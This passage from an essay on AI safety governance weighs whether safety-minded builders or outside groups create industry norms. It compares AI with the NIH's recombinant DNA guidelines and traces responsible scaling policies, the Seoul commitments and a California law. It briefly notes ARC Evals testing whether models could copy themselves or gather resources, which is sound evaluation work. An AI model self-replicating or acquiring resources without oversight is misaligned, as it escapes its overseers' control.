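| Developers should not cut corners to win a race | FLI | Anthropic, in 2026 | Yes | 3, perhaps 4 | Separate promises and no shared rule |
| Self-improving AI needs strict controls | FLI, after MIRI and FHI | Anthropic, in 2026 | Yes | 3, perhaps 4 | Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model for some research |
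| Developers should take no part in autonomous weapons | FLI | DeepMind | Yes | 4, at Anthropic | Google's reported military agreement allows them; the Pentagon penalised Anthropic for refusing |
| Developers should hold back models that people could misuse | FHI and CSER, as a question to study | OpenAI | Yes | 4 | OpenAI and Anthropic have limited some releases |
| Researchers should describe the harm their work might do | Academic computer scientists | None; NeurIPS required it of authors | – | 5, in part | A checklist |
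| Safety research should stay private by default | MIRI | None | – | 4, at MIRI only | No leading developer follows it |

Developers adopted eight of the ten norms, and a safety-minded builder was the first to adopt each one, as the builders' view predicts. But builders proposed only two of the eight, the separate board and the promise to stop competing. Outsiders proposed the other six, which counts against the idea that people without frontier systems know too little to write norms worth adopting.

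The record of first adopters somewhat overstates the role of safety-minded builders. Google adopted its own restriction on weapons a month before DeepMind signed FLI's pledge. The two texts covered different things, but under a looser definition of the norm, the first adopter would be Google, a company without safety-minded founders.

Only NeurIPS's rule reached the last stage, and no developer had to adopt it first. The conference controlled something researchers wanted, as the organisers of ImageNet did when they barred Baidu. MIRI, FHI and FLI had nothing comparable to withhold from a company. By the end of 2020 most of their norms had got no further than a text that a developer could easily change later, as Google has since done with its weapons ban and OpenAI with its promise to stop competing.

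### Why the test is weak

Laboratory staff helped write several of these norms, including the Asilomar principles and the report on malicious use. The clustering may therefore show only that companies adopt norms their own staff helped write.

Outsiders had also helped to make the builders safety-minded, as Legg's and Altman's early reading shows. A comparison between DeepMind and Facebook therefore understates the outsiders' influence, because it leaves out their part in winning the founders' sympathy. That influence still depended on a sympathetic person running the company.

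Between 2000 and 2020, hardly anyone had a dangerous AI system to restrain. A company that ignored MIRI's work on shutdown in 2016 saved no money and put nobody at risk, so its indifference is weak evidence of what it would do with a capable agent. Compliance is weak evidence too, since nobody knows whether OpenAI would have withheld GPT-2 if the model had been earning billions.

There were also very few companies. In the 2020 survey, two of the six best-known laboratories, DeepMind and OpenAI, were active on safety. A random choice of two from the six would produce that pair one time in fifteen. That would not be decisive even in a random sample, and these six are the laboratories that anyone writing about the period would pick. The ten norms are not independent cases either, because the same few dozen people were involved in most of them.

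The hardest question is what would have happened without safety-minded builders. Burden et al. credit both Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and the success of deep learning with attracting talent and money to AI safety, and do not try to separate the two. Removing DeepMind and OpenAI from the history would also change other events. Amodei and Olah might have stayed at Google Brain and built up a safety group there, and Google would then have looked like a company persuaded by outsiders. But the team Amodei led at OpenAI also built GPT-2 and GPT-3, so without it there would have been fewer powerful models to hold back, at least for a while.

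Other cases include some of the conditions missing from this one. Molecular biologists faced a similar problem in the 1970s, but they had a funder that could punish them. AI developers after 2021 had systems that were plainly worth restraining.

### Rules that a funder could enforce

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put genes from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut, but postponed the experiment when colleagues objected. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone the riskiest kinds of experiment. They also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the work, to draw up guidelines.

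About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in February 1975 to decide how recombinant DNA experiments could resume. They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated risk. Low-risk experiments needed little more than ordinary laboratory care. Riskier ones needed sealed rooms, or bacteria so weakened that they could not survive outside the laboratory. The participants thought nobody should attempt the most dangerous experiments yet.

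The NIH turned these recommendations into detailed guidelines in June 1976, and an institution that broke them could lose its grants. In 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried gene therapy on two patients abroad without the approval he needed, and the NIH took away some of his funding. The guidelines did not bind companies that worked without federal money, although Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed a 1977 ordinance that also covered private laboratories. From the late 1970s the NIH relaxed its rules as experience suggested that the early fears had been too great.

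This history supports the builders' view that the people who do the research should write its rules. The biologists at Asilomar in 1975 did the experiments themselves, so they could specify which containment suited which organism. The AI researchers and outsiders who met there in 2017 produced nothing as exact. But the biologists were ordinary practitioners who became worried about their own work, whereas safety-minded builders claim to have taken up the research in order to make it safe. This suggests that setting norms depends more on expertise than on a special kind of company.

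The recombinant DNA case suggests that outsiders can enforce norms. The NIH could make laboratories follow the guidelines because it paid for their research, and it did not have to run the best laboratory itself. No one had that power over AI. FLI's grants went mostly to academics, and Open Philanthropy never gave OpenAI enough money for OpenAI to fear losing it. By 2020 the leading laboratories depended on Google, Facebook and Microsoft, which were competing with one another and had no reason to act as the NIH had.

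### Safety frameworks after 2021

The idea of a safety framework came from outside the frontier developers. ARC Evals, a non-profit team now called METR, tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude to see whether they could copy themselves or acquire resources without human help. It also developed the responsible scaling policy, in which a company says in advance which dangerous abilities it will test for and what safeguards it must have before continuing. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023 and credited ARC Evals with the idea.

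ARC Evals was an unusually well-connected outsider. Paul Christiano had founded its parent organisation after leading alignment research at OpenAI, and ARC Evals needed the developers' permission to test their models. Its work supports part of the argument for building, since someone had to build GPT-4 before anyone could evaluate it. But the evaluators did not need their own frontier model to write a norm that frontier developers would use.

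OpenAI published its framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed on 17 May 2024. Four days later, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had promised to publish such frameworks. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Musk's xAI published theirs, or a draft, around the deadline in February 2025.

Before the Seoul summit, the only leading developers with such a framework were the three whose founders had worried about AI from the start. Anthropic's example may well have moved OpenAI and DeepMind, as the race-to-the-top theory predicts. Companies such as Meta and Amazon acted only after governments had asked. Governments might never have asked if Anthropic had not shown that a company could operate under such a policy, so its example probably helped here too, but the norm needed outside pressure to spread beyond the sympathetic developers.

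The frameworks have held up less well as restraints. In the first version of its framework, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' abilities outran its safeguards. In April 2025 OpenAI allowed itself to lower its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without similar protection. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, also considering what its competitors might do. FHI's race model predicts this behaviour. The builders' view requires the builder to keep the norm under competition as well as spread it, but the company that had set the example was among those that loosened it.

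Anthropic delayed a training run later in 2026 even though no pledge required it to, so dropping the promise did not end its caution. But without the promise, nobody else could hold the company to that caution.

Legislators have since provided some of the enforcement power that outsiders lacked before 2021. A Californian law that took effect in January 2026 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation. The law leaves the contents largely to the developer, which may weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company could therefore avoid a fine for breaking a promise to pause by withdrawing the promise first.
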